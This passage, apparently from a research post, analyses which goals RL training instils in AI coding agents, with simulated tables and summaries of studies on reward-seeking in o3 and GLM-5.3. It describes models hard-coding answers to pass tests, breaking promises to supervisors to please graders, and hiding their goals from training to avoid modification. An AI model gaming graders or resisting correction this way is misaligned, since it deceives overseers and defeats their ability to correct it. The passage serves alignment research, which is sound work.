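An agent's goal is harder to infer from its behaviour than the table suggests. An agent might replace the function because it follows a rule against outdated functions, without caring what happens next month. Such a rule applies to the program's current state, so it gives the agent no reason to keep its access after the session.

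### Which goal training reinforces

A language model can have all the concepts in these three goals before anyone rewards it for writing code, because its pretraining text describes programs that pass tests, work and keep working. But having a concept doesn't mean that training will give the model a goal based on it. Qwen3-4B represented the deadlines in its prompts but often ignored them when choosing between sums of money.

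Nor does the reward decide between goals that lead to the same test results. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such cases with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. Let s measure how strongly a response shows some trait, and let w be the response's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. If each response has a fixed trait score, the average level of the trait changes by

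Δs̄ = Cov(w, s).

The trait becomes more common if responses that show it gain probability on average. This can happen even if the trait itself isn't rewarded, as long as it tends to accompany something that is. In a small simulation, traits positively correlated with reward became more common and traits negatively correlated with it became less common.

We can apply the equation to the coding agent by treating the goal behind each response as its trait. Suppose 50% of responses come from the goal "tests pass when graded", 30% from "the code works" and 20% from "the code keeps working". Suppose also that each update scales a response's probability in proportion to the average reward for its goal. If preparing the program for the future sometimes uses up the session, the average reward might be 0.9 for "the code keeps working" and 1 for the other goals. The average across all responses is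 then 0.98, and the share from "the code keeps working" falls from 20% to 0.2 × 0.9/0.98 = 18.4%.

The table gives the percentage shares after ten such updates. In the last row, hard-coded answers always pass, while agents that try to fix the code succeed 80% of the time.

| Training tasks | Tests pass when graded | The code works | The code keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tests, plenty of time | 50.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
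| Sound tests, little time | 57.5 | 34.5 | 8.0 |
| Tests that accept hard-coded answers | 90.3 | 5.8 | 3.9 |

With sound tests and plenty of time, the starting shares never change, so the agent's goals depend on those it had before this training. Rewarding durable code would not specifically favor the goal "the code keeps working" either. If developers upgraded the library before running the tests, an agent that only wanted to pass would also prepare for the upgrade. The upgrade would make the episode longer, but the agent's goal could still extend only to the end of that episode.

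The longer-term goal is also no longer at a disadvantage if the agent understands training. An agent that wants its code to last could skip the extra work whenever that work might lower its score, so that training doesn't change its goal. Its responses would then score as well as those of agents with the other goals.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The variety of the training could also affect which goal becomes dominant. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough variety it can become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

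The reasoning applies to the coding agent. Aiming for whatever the grader rewards helps with essays, maths and code, while aiming for working code helps only with code. An agent trained on all three would therefore get more practice at pleasing graders than at any single skill. "Tests pass when graded" would then be one case of a broader goal, which is to produce whatever the grader rewards.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for such a shift in OpenAI's o3. They used versions of the model saved during a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The copies then worked on a coding task in which they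 could keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the two rates matters more than either rate alone, because the documents mention honesty so often that they may have made the models more honest regardless of the grader's stated preferences. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises.

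Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with arbitrary coding styles, such as whether to use double quotes. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, while its choices between other authorities changed little. So the training seems to have made it more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to stated preferences in general.

The effect may depend on the model or the training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

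The o3 results make it more likely that the coding agent's goal is "tests pass when graded" than "the code works", but they don't show how far into the future that goal extends. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A model that wants approval for its own sake could want it only in this session or in every future session. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that fit training equally well, so a high score isn't enough to identify the motive.

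### Stopping without a concept of later

Some time-limited goals do not require a concept of time. Carlsmith describes a model that cares whether its answer is honest but not about anything the answer causes. Its goal extends no further than the answer, though honesty has nothing to do with dates or episodes. Similarly, a coding agent could follow the rule "edit the program while a test fails, and stop when all of them pass". It would never act to affect what happens next month, even if its activations did not distinguish now from later.

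Carlsmith suggests that a model's goal might also be limited by a number of simulated steps, tokens or clicks instead of by calendar time. If the model learns to finish each task within 100 clicks, those clicks could take a minute in training and a month in a project where it has to wait for people to reply. Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because an episode is a period of calendar time, which a limit in other units may not match.

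The contrast between present and future also doesn't match the boundary of an episode well. A goal limited to the episode requires a distinction between before and after grading. At step 20 of a session, a test run at step 45 and one next month are both in the future, but only the first is inside the episode. A tense probe would put both under "later", and the probes that forecast an agent's test results covered only results within the agent's own run.

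At least one model can express something close to that distinction in words. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions might affect training and its behaviour beyond the current episode. In the paper's examples, the model appears to believe that the goals it is protecting match what its developers want. So if such a model fails to learn a time-limited goal, the reason is probably not that it lacks a concept of the episode.

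Developers may not want a strict time limit on a model's goals. Carlsmith points out that a company training a model to be harmless wants it to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. The training may consist of short conversations, but it should prevent harm that would occur long after they end. A refusal doesn't show how far into the future the model's goals extend, since the model may care about the future victims or may follow a rule against answering such requests.

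A model with a short-term goal can also serve long-term purposes. In another of Carlsmith's examples, someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year and asks an AI for plans. The AI's only goal is the immediate reward for each suggestion. Its best way to earn that reward is to give good long-term advice, provided the person can recognise good suggestions. Otherwise, the AI will learn to produce plans that only look good.

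### Can representations reveal a goal's scope?

When two goals earn equal reward, something other than reward must determine which one a model learns, and it may be the features most prominent in the model. This is the best argument for inferring a goal's time scope from representations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents from over 100 training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments and found that salient features drive which goal carries over. If language models behave similarly, a model with a strong signal for "passes now" and a weak one for "will still pass next month" should be more likely to learn the time-limited goal.

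If a model's activations are identical in two situations, its output probabilities must be identical too. A model whose activations don't reflect whether a function will disappear before or after grading can't treat those cases differently, so it can't pursue a goal that depends on the difference. It is hard to show that the information is absent, because a probe can fail when the model stores the information in a form that the probe can't read.

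The argument against inferring a longer-term goal from a concept of persistence is that a capable model needs the concept whatever its goal, for example to answer questions about next month's release or to write durable code when a user asks for it. Suppose researchers could find a persistence signal in 95% of agents whose goal is for their code to keep working and in 90% of agents whose goal is only to pass the tests. Finding the signal would multiply the odds of the longer-term goal by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence. Failing to find it would multiply them by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. Absence would therefore be stronger evidence, but it would be rare in capable models.

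Evidence that the signal affects the agent's choices would be more useful, and the method Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could provide it. An experimenter could fine-tune two copies of a coding agent on invented documents, so that one expects a certain function to be removed a month after grading and the other expects it to remain for years. Both sets of documents would state that the tests run only once and that the grader ignores durability. An agent whose only goal is to pass the tests, or to have the code work when handed in, should use the function equally often in both cases. An agent whose goal is for its code to keep working should avoid the function when it expects the removal. If removing the persistence signal from the activations eliminated that difference, the signal would have helped cause the choice.

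The agent might still avoid the function out of a habit of writing tidy code. To check for this, the experimenter could make the function unavoidable during the session, then offer the agent a chance to schedule a replacement after grading. If the habit applies only to code the agent is writing, the agent would have no reason to accept.
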